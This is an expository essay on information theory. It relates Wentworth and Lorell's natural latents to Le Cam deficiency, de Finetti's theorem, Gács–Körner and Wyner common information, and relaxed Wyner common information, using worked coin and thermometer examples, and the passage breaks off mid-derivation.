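Lucien Le Cam developed a more tolerant theory in his 1964 paper *Sufficiency and Approximate Sufficiency*, and Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, reviews what grew out of it. The idea is to ask how well someone who has only the statistic T could imitate the full data without knowing the parameter. If T is the number of heads, she can imitate them perfectly by placing that many heads at random among the 1,000 positions. For other statistics, the *deficiency* is the error of the best imitation, under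 whichever value of the parameter is worst for it:

δ = inf_K sup_θ ‖K(P_θ^T) − P_θ^X‖

P_θ^T and P_θ^X are the distributions of T and X when the parameter is θ, and K is a rule for generating imitation data from T. The bars stand for total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

Deficiency limits how much expected loss can increase when decisions use only T instead of the full data. Suppose the deficiency is 0.01 and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Then for any procedure that uses the full data, some procedure that uses only T has an expected loss at most 0.01 higher, whatever the parameter is. The user can generate imitation data from T and apply the original procedure to them.

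Mediation error bounds an average version of the same quantity. If T is a function of X1 with a mediation error of ε bits, Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance between the imitation and the real data to √(0.35ε), or about 0.06 for an error of 0.01 bits. The average is over values of X2, which takes the place of the parameter, so the imitation could still be bad for an improbable value of X2. A single divergence isn't enough to calculate the deficiency, though. Liese shows that even when the parameter has only two possible values, the deficiency is the largest gap over a family of divergences.

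A later paper comes closer to leave-one-out redundancy. Le Cam (1974), in *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations*, asked how much n observations add to m of them, and bounded a measure he called "insufficiency" by

√(2D(n − m)/n)

where D is a coefficient for the dimension of the parameter space. For 999 observations out of 1,000 the bound is 0.045√D. With D fixed, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as does the limit that Pinsker's inequality gives for Carol's posterior draw. Le Cam also found infinite-dimensional cases in which the deficiency stays away from zero when there is just one additional observation, however many came before it. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition that 999 rolls of a die are nearly as good as 1,000 is therefore safe for a die, but it can fail for a model with infinitely many parameters.

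None of this makes latents unique across two views of the world. Carol's complete record of flips and her count of heads both have zero deficiency for the bias, although the record contains hundreds of bits that the count leaves out. Le Cam's distance, the larger of the deficiencies in the two directions, doesn't establish uniqueness either, because it compares distributions and not the variables themselves. Carol's two batches each consist of 1,000 flips with the same probabilities, so they are at distance zero as evidence about the bias, but neither batch's count determines the other's. Wentworth and Lorell bound H(Λ'|Λ), the uncertainty about one variable given the value of the other on the same occasion. Approximate sufficiency yields such a bound only if we add redundancy, the condition that the other observable nearly determines the statistic.

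## Exchangeable observations and de Finetti's theorem

Carol starts with an unknown bias and derives her predictions about the flips from it. In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti started from the predictions instead. He assumed only that they don't depend on the order of the flips, and showed that anyone who predicts this way must predict as if the coin had an unknown bias.

Flips are *exchangeable* if rearranging them never changes their joint distribution. Carol's flips are exchangeable because she considers heads, heads, tails exactly as likely as tails, heads, heads. They are not independent, since a run of heads leads her to expect more heads. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite stretch of it is. According to de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence of flips has exactly one probability distribution μ over biases such that, for every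 n,

P[x1, ..., xn] = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dμ(θ)

where k is the number of heads among the n flips. The flips are therefore independent given the bias θ, and μ is the prior for θ. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) recount in their review *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, Hewitt and Savage later extended the theorem to much more general observations, and Bayesians have long used it to defend subjective probability. Carol doesn't need to believe that coins have true biases. If she thinks the order is irrelevant, her predictions already contain one.

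The bias can also be recovered from an infinite sequence of observations. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for any finite set of outcomes, in which the latent is a list of probabilities, one per outcome, and the observed frequencies converge to it with probability 1.

### An exact natural latent

Let the observable X1 be all the odd-numbered flips in an infinite exchangeable sequence, and let X2 be all the even-numbered ones. Let Λ be the bias, defined as the limiting frequency of heads. All the flips are independent given Λ, so X1 and X2 are too, which makes Λ a mediator. The frequency of heads converges to Λ among the odd flips and among the even flips, so Λ is a function of each observable alone and satisfies the deterministic redundancy condition. Both conditions hold with zero error, so de Finetti's bias meets the definition of an exact natural latent.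 The same argument works for any two infinite subsequences with no flips in common.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems compare latents that people already have. De Finetti proved that a latent exists, from a symmetry in the predictions.

The maximality of natural latents also has a counterpart here. *Information in probability* (Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2022) describes the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, under which any event unaffected by finite rearrangements of a sequence of independent and identically distributed observations has probability zero or one. Reordering a few odd flips can't change a redund between the odd and even flips, because the redund can also be found from the even flips. By the law, the redund therefore can't vary once the bias is fixed, so the bias determines it.

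To show that the bias is also minimal, suppose Bob models the same flips with a latent M, perhaps the internal state of a neural network, and the odd and even flips are independent given M. The limiting frequencies of the odd and even flips are then independent given M as well. But they are always equal, and two independent variables can be equal with certainty only if both are constant. M therefore determines the bias. De Finetti's uniqueness claim doesn't include this elementary step. His claim is that two people who make the same predictions must share the same prior μ if both treat the flips as independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, which Bob's network may not do.

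### Finite sequences

The conclusion of de Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite exchangeable sequence. If you draw both balls from a bag holding one red and one black, red then black is as likely as black then red, so the draws are exchangeable. But if they were independent given a shared bias, both could be the same colour, which is impossible here. Gavalakis and colleagues credit this example to Persi Diaconis.

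The two draws nevertheless have an exact natural latent, which is the colour that came first. The colour of either ball determines it, and once it is known, neither ball adds anything about the other. Mediation requires only that the observables be independent given the latent. De Finetti's formula also requires both draws to have the same distribution for every value of the latent, and here they don't.

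What survives is an approximation for the early part of a longer sequence. Diaconis and David Freedman worked out how good it is in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose n exchangeable observations can each take c values. Then the distribution of the first k of them is within a total variation distance of

ck/n

of some mixture of independent, identically distributed observations. Another bound, k(k − 1)/2n, holds even if the number of possible values is infinite. (Diaconis and Freedman define the distance to be twice as large, so their own formulas are 2ck/n and k(k − 1)/n.) They also gave examples in which the error does shrink only at these rates.

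The proof compares two ways of drawing balls from an urn. The urn holds n balls, each marked with the result of one flip. Given the total number of heads, the first k flips are like k balls drawn without replacement. Draws with replacement would be independent. When k is much smaller than n, they would rarely pick the same ball twice, so replacement makes little difference. Given the total, the first k flips therefore behave almost like independent flips of a coin whose bias is the proportion of heads among all n flips.

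Since 2021 Lampros Gavalakis, Ioannis Kontoyiannis and several co-authors have proved similar results with Kullback–Leibler divergence. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2021) gives a bound of 5k² ln n/(n − k) nats (1 nat ≈ 1.44 bits) for k of n coin flips. The proof first bounds the dependence that remains among the k flips once the total number of heads is known, which is the mediation error of the total. It averages over the total only at the end, which turns the result into a statement about mixtures.

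Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2023), in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, used a different mediator, a block of later flips. The argument is easiest to follow for k = 2. Consider how much flip 1 reveals about flip 2 after an observer has seen no other flips, then one other flip, then two, and so on up to all n − 2. By exchangeability, each of these amounts equals what flip 1 reveals about the next flip in a growing sequence. By the chain rule for mutual information, they add up to what flip 1 reveals about all the other flips together, which can't exceed H(X1). There are n − 1 amounts, so at least one of them is no larger than H(X1)/(n − 1). For 1,000 flips, some block of other flips must leave at most 0.001 bits of dependence between flips 1 and 2. The general bound is

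k(k − 1) H(X1) / 2(n − k + 1)

The sharpest rate for finitely many values comes from an older result by Stam on sampling, which Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis converted into a de Finetti theorem. Gavalakis and colleagues give the bound as

(c − 1) k(k − 1) / 2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)

again in units of 1.44 bits. The bounds differ enormously for the first ten of 1,000 flips:

| Source of the bound | Approximate mediator | Quantity bounded | Bound |
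|---|---|---|---|
| Diaconis and Freedman | Proportion of heads in all 1,000 flips | Total variation | 0.02 |
| Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis | The same | Divergence | 5.0 bits |
| Berta and colleagues | A block of later flips | Divergence | 0.045 bits |
| Stam's result, in the review by Gavalakis and colleagues | Proportion of heads in all 1,000 flips | Divergence | 0.00007 bits |

Under Carol's uniform prior, the ten flips have only 1.6 bits of dependence, so the 2021 bound is useless at this length, while the one based on Stam's result is very tight. A mediator's quality also depends heavily on the choice of observables. For example, the number of heads in 1,000 flips is a poor mediator for all 1,000 but an excellent one for the first ten.

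All of these theorems guarantee an approximate mediator, but none bounds H(Λ'|Λ), the uncertainty about one person's latent given another's. A small mediation error isn't enough to bound it. Suppose Alice explains the first ten of Carol's 1,000 flips by the total number of heads in all 1,000, and Bob explains them by a complete record of the last 990. Each latent leaves about 0.00003 bits of dependence among the ten flips, but Bob's record contains about 700 bits that Alice's total doesn't determine. Approximate agreement also needs redundancy, which the finite de Finetti theorems don't require.

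### Half a bit between two runs

The bias satisfies redundancy exactly when there are infinitely many flips, but under the stochastic form it doesn't come close to doing so for finite runs, even long ones.

Let X1 and X2 be two runs of n flips each and let Λ be the bias. The mediation error is zero. After the first run, Carol's distribution for the bias is close to a normal distribution with variance σ² = θ(1 − θ)/n. A normal distribution has entropy ½ log2(2πeσ²). (For a continuous variable this measures spread relative to a fixed scale, and only differences between such entropies count as information.) The second run doubles the data and halves the variance, so the redundancy error is

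I(Λ;X2|X1) ≈ ½ log2(2πeσ²) − ½ log2(2πeσ²/2) = ½ bit

The length of the runs cancels out. With a uniform prior, the exact error rises from 0.20 bits for one flip per run to 0.42 for ten, 0.49 for 100 and 0.499 for 1,000. For pairs of normally distributed variables, the error approaches the same half-bit limit as their correlation approaches 1.

The error disappears only with infinitely many flips, because a bias has infinitely many decimal places and only an infinite run determines them all. A hundred times as many flips give Carol roughly one more digit, so after any finite run some digits are still uncertain, and a second run would help her estimate them.

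The error is larger in Wentworth and Lorell's own example, a six-sided die. The die has five independent probabilities, since the sixth follows from the others. Doubling the data halves the variance in all five directions, so the redundancy error of the bias between two long runs of rolls is about 2.5 bits.

The exact bias can't satisfy the deterministic form for any finite ε, because H(Λ|Xi) is infinite even when Xi contains a million flips. The bias has to be rounded first. In his July 2024 post, johnswentworth does this informally, claiming that either batch of 1,000 rolls gives the die's bias "to reasonable precision".

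Rounded to a fixed precision, the bias of Carol's coin becomes a better redund but a worse mediator as the data grow. For example, we can divide the possible biases into ten equal intervals and take the interval that contains the true bias as the latent. With two runs of 500 flips, each run leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the interval (the redundancy error), mostly from cases where the bias lies near a boundary. The interval leaves about 0.64 bits of dependence between the runs (the mediation error), because both carry information about where in the interval the bias lies. With a million flips per run, the redundancy error falls to about 0.01 bits, but the mediation error rises to about 5.6 bits, because each run now determines the bias much more precisely than the interval does.

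### Two batches or a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell expect much better bounds from two batches of 500 rolls than from 1,000 separate rolls, and they are right for the deterministic definition in the same paper. After a single flip of Carol's coin, 3.05 of the 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the interval remain, compared with 0.44 bits after a batch of 500 flips.

For the unrounded bias and the stochastic form, two batches gave a bound of 1 bit and single flips gave 0.72. Two is in fact the worst possible number of batches. The information that n flips carry about the bias grows like ½ log2 n. If Carol divides her flips into m equal batches, each batch therefore adds about ½ log2[m/(m − 1)] bits to what the others provide, and the bound is the sum over all the batches:

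(m/2) log2[m/(m − 1)]

This comes to 0.83 bits for four batches and 0.76 for ten. A die has five free probabilities, so every total is five times as large. Splitting the rolls in half gives a bound of about 5 bits, and leaving out one roll at a time gives about 3.6. Neither bound becomes small with more rolls.

### Observables without symmetry

Natural latents don't require exchangeability. Two chunks of gas can share a temperature even if one is twice the size of the other and their molecules have quite different joint distributions. Wentworth and Lorell also consider a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. In their example, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over T steps, while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. They expect the conserved component to be an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state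 T steps later. Reordering the states in time would change their joint distribution, so de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply.

Probability theorists had already weakened the symmetry in other ways. The online notebook *Exchangeable Random Sequences* describes de Finetti's theorem as a special case of a decomposition for *stationary* processes, whose statistics stay the same over time. Such a process is a mixture of *ergodic* ones, in which long-run averages don't depend on chance. An observer can identify the ergodic component from the long-run behaviour of either the past or the future, so it is a redund. But it usually isn't a mediator between past and future. For example, today's weather helps predict tomorrow's even if you already know the city's climate. The conserved component of the Markov chain avoids this problem because the T steps in between scramble everything else.

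Trotter and Winkler proved, without assuming any symmetry, that every sufficiently long sequence of random variables with a fixed number of possible values contains a subsequence of any chosen length that is nearly a mixture of independent, identically distributed variables. Because the theorem only guarantees that such a subsequence exists somewhere in the sequence, Alice and Bob can't use it to find out whether two observables they have already chosen have a natural latent.

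## Gács–Körner and Wyner common information

De Finetti's theorem is about long sequences of similar observations. In the 1970s, information theorists instead studied two random variables with any joint distribution and tried to measure what the two have in common. Péter Gács and János Körner (1973) looked for the largest variable that two observers can each compute when each sees only one of the two. In the vocabulary of natural latents, this is the largest exact redund. Aaron Wyner (1975) looked for the smallest variable that accounts for all the dependence between the two, which is the smallest exact mediator.

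### Extracting a shared variable

Suppose the mint strikes a long series of pairs. Alice sees only the first coin of each pair and Bob sees only the second. Without communicating, each computes a string from the coins, and the two strings have to match with probability close to 1. A fixed string of zeros always matches but contains no randomness, so Gács and Körner asked how many random bits per pair the strings can contain. As Yu and Tan (2022) explain in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, the answer is

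C_GK = max H(Λ), over all Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

The formula involves a single pair of coins and a variable on which Alice and Bob agree with certainty. Using a longer series and allowing a small chance of mismatch therefore doesn't raise the rate.

The maximum can be found from a diagram that lists the possible values of X1 in one column and those of X2 in another, with a line between any two values that can occur together. A variable that both Alice and Bob can compute must take the same value at both ends of every line, so it is constant on each connected group of values. The group's label is itself such a variable, because either observable identifies the group. Yu and Tan call this label the *common part* of the two observables. Every exact redund is a function of the common part, whose entropy is C_GK.

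For the fair coins with matching letters, lines join A-coins only to A-coins and B-coins only to B-coins, so there are two equally likely groups and C_GK is 1 bit. For the bent coins, heads and tails can occur in every combination, so all the values belong to one group and C_GK is zero.

Longer series don't help with the bent coins. Hans Witsenhausen studied *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation between any function of X1 and any function of X2, and showed that it is the same for a series of independent pairs as for one pair. For the bent coins it is 0.64. So if Alice and Bob each produce a fair bit, they can agree at most 82% of the time, however many coins they toss. They can reach that limit by each reporting their first toss.

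### Generating the dependence

Wyner's problem runs in the opposite direction. Two machines in separate rooms have to imitate the mint's bent coins, one printing results for X1 and the other for X2. Each machine has its own source of randomness, and both receive the same random string. One shared bit per pair is enough, since it can specify the kind of pair and each machine can then toss a suitably bent coin. Wyner proved that the lowest possible rate for a long series is

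C_W = min I(Λ;X1,X2), over all Λ with I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0

For the bent coins, the kind of pair attains this minimum, and C_W is 0.742 bits. The machines can therefore imitate 1,000 pairs with roughly 742 shared bits, plus a margin that becomes negligible per pair as the series grows. They are given the same random list beforehand, containing about 2^742 of the 2^1000 possible sequences of kinds, and the shared bits select one sequence from it. Because coins often land against their bias, many different sequences of kinds can produce the same results, so the list gives almost the same distribution of results as the full set would.

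Both quantities also appear in a compression problem that Wyner studied with Robert Gray. A sender who sees both series sends one shared message to Alice and Bob and a private message to each. Alice must reconstruct the first series and Bob the second. If the combined rate of the three messages may not exceed the joint entropy of the two series, the smallest possible shared message has rate C_W. If instead Alice and Bob may each receive no more bits than the entropy of their own series, the largest possible shared message has rate C_GK.

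With the bent coins, the first scheme uses 0.742 shared bits and 0.469 private bits for each person, which add up to the joint entropy of 1.68 bits. But Alice receives 1.21 bits to reconstruct a toss with an entropy of only 1 bit. The extra 0.21 bits are the stochastic redundancy error of the kind of pair. They are information about the kind that is relevant to Bob's coin but can't be learned from Alice's own coin.

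### Mutual information lies between them

A single identity, which holds for every latent, relates both quantities to mutual information:

I(Λ;X1,X2) = I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) − I(X1;X2|Λ)

The left side is the information the latent gives about the observables. The right side is their mutual information, plus the two stochastic redundancy errors, minus the mediation error. To derive it, expand the information that X1 gives about X2 and Λ together in two ways:

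I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

Adding I(Λ;X2|X1) to both sides and rearranging gives the identity.

If Λ is an exact mediator, the last term of the identity is zero, and Λ gives at least I(X1;X2) bits about the observables. If Λ is the common part, both redundancy errors are zero and the left side is just its entropy, which therefore can't exceed I(X1;X2). Hence

C_GK ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ C_W

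The identity also shows that the lower gap equals the mediation error of the common part, and that the upper gap equals the smallest possible sum of the two redundancy errors for an exact mediator. The 2014 paper *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* includes a lemma that C_W exceeds the mutual information by at most δ exactly when some exact mediator has redundancy errors that sum to at most δ.

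If an exact natural latent Λ exists, all its errors are zero, so the identity reduces to H(Λ) = I(X1;X2). C_GK is at least H(Λ) because Λ is a redund, and C_W is at most H(Λ) because Λ is a mediator. C_GK, C_W and the mutual information are therefore equal. Conversely, if C_GK equals the mutual information, the common part has no mediation error, so it is an exact natural latent.

Yu and Tan credit the lower inequality and its equality condition to the 1973 paper by Gács and Körner. In *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, Csirmaz (2023) describes the condition using the table of joint probabilities, which has a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. Each connected group of values forms a block of the table, and equality holds when X1 and X2 are independent within every block. This condition, which was available 50 years before the term "natural latent", is a complete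 test for whether an exact natural latent exists.

Coins with matching letters pass the test if they are fair. If the mint stamps the letters on its bent coins, the table still has an A-block and a B-block, but the tosses are dependent within each block. The letter is then the largest redund, with 1 bit of entropy, and 0.32 bits of dependence remain between the tosses given the letter.

The condition also agrees with the earlier test based on minimal sufficient statistics, H(S1) = I(X1;X2). According to *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025), replacing the two observables with sufficient statistics changes neither C_GK nor C_W. If S1 and S2 determine each other, their mutual information and both common informations all equal H(S1).

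### An earlier name for the same definition

Vinod and Manoj Prabhakaran gave exact natural latents a name of their own. In *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012) say that a variable Q *perfectly resolves* X1 and X2 if

I(X1;X2|Q) = 0 and H(Q|X1) = H(Q|X2) = 0

These are Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions in the deterministic form, with every error set to zero.

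Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran were interested in a problem from cryptography. Alice and Bob want to draw outputs from a given joint distribution by exchanging messages, without either learning more about the other's output than their own output reveals. If they start with no correlated data, they can do this only if some Q perfectly resolves the outputs. When such a Q exists, Alice draws it and sends it to Bob, and each of them then draws an output from its conditional distribution given Q. Mediation ensures that the outputs have the correct joint distribution. Redundancy keeps the protocol secure, because Bob could have worked out Q from his own output.

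Their paper also treats imperfect cases. It uses the name *tension* for three numbers, I(Q;X2|X1), I(Q;X1|X2) and I(X1;X2|Q). The first two are the stochastic redundancy errors of Q, and the third is its mediation error. So one definition already included all three error measures for two observables in 2012. They used these measures to bound how efficiently Alice and Bob can turn one kind of correlated data into another, but didn't compare the latents of two different models.

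### The double Markov theorem

The equality C_W = I(X1;X2) also implies that an exact natural latent exists, but the proof takes one more step. Under this equality, the smallest mediator has zero redundancy error in the stochastic form, but it may be partly random and so not a function of either observable.

Information theorists write A − B − C, a *Markov chain*, when A and C are independent given B. Exact stochastic redundancy amounts to two chains, Λ − X1 − X2 and Λ − X2 − X1. By the double Markov theorem, which Imre Csiszár and János Körner include in their textbook as Problem 16.25, these imply

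Λ − U − (X1,X2)

where U is the common part. Once someone knows U, the observables give no further information about Λ.

Yu and Tan prove the theorem using connected groups of values. Each value of X1 or X2 implies certain probabilities for Λ. If a value of X1 and a value of X2 can occur together, exact redundancy forces them to imply the same probabilities, as Wentworth and Lorell also point out. A chain of such pairs links all the values in a group, so the probabilities for Λ depend only on the group.

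Rudolf Ahlswede and Körner used the result to rewrite C_GK as the largest value of I(Λ;X1,X2) over all exact stochastic redunds. Making a latent partly random therefore doesn't let it give more information about the observables. The remaining case of equality also follows. If C_W equals the mutual information, the smallest mediator is an exact stochastic redund that gives I(X1;X2) bits, so C_GK must be at least I(X1;X2).

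Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that if all three numbers in the tension are zero for some latent, then some variable perfectly resolves the observables. So the step from an exact stochastic natural latent to a deterministic one was already known in 2012.

When all the errors are zero, the double Markov theorem corresponds to the corollary that a natural latent determines every redund, but it also covers partly random redunds and works even if no natural latent exists, since there is always a common part. It doesn't cover mediators, so to obtain Theorem 1 we also need the fact that every exact mediator determines the common part.

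Yu and Tan use that fact to check Wyner's formula on an example where each observable consists of a shared variable V and some private noise. They argue that any mediator must determine V, because V is a function of both X1 and X2, which are independent given the mediator. The argument doesn't depend on the private noise, so it applies to any exact redund. It is the exact case of Theorem 1, and Yu and Tan treat it as a routine step. Together with the double Markov theorem, it also yields the exact stochastic version, since the mediator determines U and a redund gives no further information about the observables once U is known.

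### Two noisy bits

The examples so far contain either a perfect shared letter or a good deal of noise. To see what happens in between, take the letters on the mint's coins as the observables and suppose that, with probability 0.01, the mint replaces the second letter with a new random one. Half of the replacements happen to match, so the letters differ in 0.5% of pairs. But A can now occur with B, the two groups merge, and C_GK falls from 1 bit to zero. The mutual information barely changes. If h(p) is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p, then

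I(X1;X2) = 1 − h(0.005) = 0.955 bits

In the second example X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it, flipped with probability p = 0.1. C_GK is zero again and the mutual information is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits. Wyner worked out the smallest mediator for this case. It is a hidden fair bit that X1 and X2 each copy, independently, with error probability a. The two copies differ with probability 2a(1 − a), which has to equal p, so

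a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2

C_W = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a)

For p = 0.1, a is 0.053 and C_W is 0.873 bits. The mint's bent coins have the same structure, with a = 0.1 and p = 0.18. According to *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019), explicit formulas exist for only a few other cases, including pairs of normally distributed variables.

| Observables | C_GK | Mutual information | C_W |
|---|---|---|---|
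| Matching letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second letter replaced with probability 0.01 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Fair bit flipped with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| The mint's bent coins | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| Bent coins with matching letters | 1 | 1.320 | 1.742 |

C_GK is fragile because it depends only on which combinations are possible, however improbable. One wrong letter in a trillion pairs would also reduce it to zero. C_W, by contrast, changes continuously with the joint distribution.

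Natural latents handle the slightly noisy letters much better than C_GK does. The first coin's letter, taken as the latent, is an exact mediator and a function of X1, and X2 leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. By Theorem 1, any other exact mediator also leaves at most 0.045 bits of uncertainty about that letter.

Two older results are relevant to this sort of approximation. Csiszár and Prakash Narayan proved a lemma that is an approximate counterpart of the double Markov theorem, and Yu and Tan use the lemma in their proof of the Gács–Körner result. Suppose Alice computes one variable from her data, Bob computes another from his, and the two differ with probability at most ε. Then Alice's variable equals some function of the common part, except with probability δ(ε), which shrinks to zero as ε does. The bound holds for series of any length, but δ depends on the joint distribution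 of the observables. For the noisy letters, Alice and Bob can each report their own letter and disagree with probability 0.005. The common part is a constant, so the best guess based on it is wrong half the time, and δ(0.005) is at least 0.5. Theorem 1 has no such dependence on the distribution. It also compares the redund with an arbitrary mediator, whereas the lemma involves no mediator.

The second result shows that small changes in the joint distribution can't raise the errors of a latent very much. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran keep the rule that generates the latent from the observables and change the distribution of the observables by a total variation distance of ε. Each of the three errors then grows by at most

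2h(ε) + ε log2 m

where m is the number of possible values of whichever observable has more of them. Perfectly matching letters have an exact natural latent, and the noisy letters are at a distance of 0.005 from them, so the noisy letters have a latent with no error above 0.096 bits. This theorem implies that every distribution close enough to one with an exact natural latent has an approximate natural latent, at least in the stochastic form. It says nothing about whether two such latents determine each other.

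### Smallest mediators can disagree

Wyner's common information is a minimum, and more than one latent can attain it. In the example of the flipped bit, suppose Alice's and Bob's models each contain a hidden bit of the kind Wyner described, and the two bits are independent given the observables. Both are exact mediators and carry the minimum 0.873 bits of information about the observables. But when X1 and X2 differ, each hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Overall, the hidden bits disagree one time in 18, and knowing one leaves 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the other.

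The smallest mediator in Wyner's sense is therefore not always a function of every mediator. For instance, X1 is also an exact mediator, and it leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about either hidden bit. An exact natural latent is both the smallest mediator and a function of every mediator because, since it is redundant, every mediator determines it. C_GK doesn't have this problem, because the common part has the highest entropy of any exact redund and determines all the others.

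The coding theorems of Gács, Körner and Wyner describe rates over long series of independent pairs, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorems apply to a single draw. The temperature of a single container of gas can be a natural latent. The inequalities above still hold for a single draw, because they follow from the formulas for C_GK and C_W alone, and those formulas refer to a single pair of observables. The difference does affect how to interpret the values of C_GK and C_W. Wyner's machines need only approximate the target distribution over a long series. Yu and Tan show that if the machines' output must have exactly the right distribution, a flipped bit requires more shared randomness than C_W, even when the length of the shared string can vary.

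### More variables and methods of estimation

*The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) extends Wyner's definition to any number of observables:

C_W = min I(Λ;X1,...,Xn), over all Λ that make X1,...,Xn independent

Tyagi, Narayan and Gupta extended the Gács–Körner problem in the same way, requiring that every observer be able to extract the variable. Adding an observable never increases C_GK, because one more observer has to compute the variable, and never decreases C_W, because the latent has more dependence to explain. An exact natural latent is therefore even rarer for many observables than for two. The extended Gács–Körner problem corresponds to the deterministic form of redundancy, and neither extension has a counterpart to the leave-one-out form of redundancy.

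These quantities are hard to compute from data. In *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables*, Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues (2016) describe the search for Wyner's smallest latent as an unsolved problem in general. They instead fix the number of latents and minimise the dependence that remains among the observables. They measure this dependence by *total correlation*, the divergence of the joint distribution from the one that treats the variables as independent. Conditioned on the latents, total correlation equals Wentworth and Lorell's mediation error for n observables.

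Their method finds the single latent that reduces total correlation the most, subtracts its contribution from each observable, and repeats the search on what is left. When the data are normally distributed and the latents are weighted sums of the observables, the computation for each step grows only linearly with the number of observables. But the method has no redundancy condition, so a latent it finds may depend on all the observables at once, and Theorem 1 does not guarantee that someone else's model would contain it.

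*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman et al., 2023) trains a neural network to compress two images into shared and private latents and then reconstruct the images. The shared latent can be random, but both images must imply the same probabilities for it. Under that requirement, allowing randomness can't raise the maximum above C_GK, by the argument behind the double Markov theorem. In training, the paper replaces the requirement with a penalty on the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which makes the shared latent an approximate redund.

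One test of the method used pairs of computer-generated scenes. The object had the same size, shape and viewing angle in both scenes, but the colours of the object, floor and wall varied independently. The shared latent captured 2.73 of the 3 bits that specify the size, 1.98 of the 2 bits for the shape and 3.83 of the 3.91 bits for the angle, and almost no information about the colours. Either image determines the size, shape and angle, and the images have nothing else in common. These three properties therefore form an exact natural latent of the two images, which the network recovered to a good approximation.

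## How small both errors can be at once

The mint's slightly noisy letters have no exact natural latent, but some latents come close. For other observables, no latent comes close. Their common part may leave all the dependence unexplained, and Wyner's smallest mediator has redundancy errors. The 2026 LessWrong series that opens with *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* studies the latents between these two extremes. For normally distributed (Gaussian) observables, it gives an exact curve showing how much one kind of error must rise as the other falls.

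Suppose two thermometers hang in the container of gas. The temperature varies from day to day, and each thermometer adds a random error of its own. If the temperature and the errors follow normal distributions, so do the readings X1 and X2. Let the errors make up 10% of the variance of each reading. The correlation ρ between the readings is then 0.9, and they share

I(X1;X2) = ½ log2[1/(1 − ρ²)] = 1.198 bits

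The temperature is an exact mediator, because the errors are independent. It is also the smallest mediator in Wyner's sense, with

C_W = ½ log2[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] = 2.124 bits

But a second reading always improves an estimate of the temperature made from the first alone, so the temperature has a redundancy error of 0.463 bits for each thermometer. Could another latent do better?

### Wyner's problem with a budget

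The identity that placed mutual information between the two kinds of common information also answers this question. Rearranged, it reads

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The left side is the total redundancy error in the stochastic form. On the right, the observables fix the mutual information. If we also fix the mediation error at m bits, only I(Λ;X1,X2) can vary. So among these latents, the one with the least redundancy error carries the least information about the observables.

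Finding it is Wyner's problem with some slack:

C_m = min I(Λ;X1,X2), over all Λ with I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ m

Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar, who wrote *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, call this *relaxed Wyner common information* and trace it to an auxiliary quantity in Wyner's own paper of 1975. With m = 0 it is C_W. Once m reaches I(X1;X2) it is zero, because a constant latent is then good enough. In between, the least total redundancy error is

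C_m − I(X1;X2) + m

The definition also admits latents with a mediation error below m, but these can't have a smaller total. C_m is a convex function of m, so the total is convex too, and it falls to zero when m reaches I(X1;X2). A convex function can't increase before it reaches its minimum, so raising m never increases the total. This holds for any joint distribution.

Gastpar and Sula (2020) point out in *Common Information Components Analysis* that nobody has an explicit formula for C_m for most distributions. Even for a fair bit and its noisy copy, they can cite only a bound and a conjecture. For the mint's bent coins, we therefore know the two ends of the curve but not its exact shape. The total redundancy error is at least 0.742 − 0.320 = 0.42 bits when there is no mediation error, and it can be zero when the mediation error is 0.320 bits.

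### The curve for two thermometers

For normally distributed pairs, Sula and Gastpar did find a formula. It is easiest to read if we describe the budget by a correlation s, chosen so that a normal pair with correlation s has m bits of mutual information:

m = ½ log2[1/(1 − s²)]

C_m = ½ log2[(1 + ρ)(1 − s) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + s))]

Here s runs from 0 to ρ. It is the correlation that remains between the two readings for someone who knows the best latent. When we add m to C_m and subtract I(X1;X2), the factors 1 − ρ and 1 − s cancel, and the least total redundancy error is

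log2[(1 + ρ)/(1 + s)]

The larger of the two redundancy errors is at least half the total, so no latent can get both of them below

½ log2[(1 + ρ)/(1 + s)]

The following latent attains this limit. Let Λ be normal with variance 1, and write the readings, rescaled to variance 1, as

X1 = √q Λ + √(1 − q) N1

X2 = √q Λ + √(1 − q) N2

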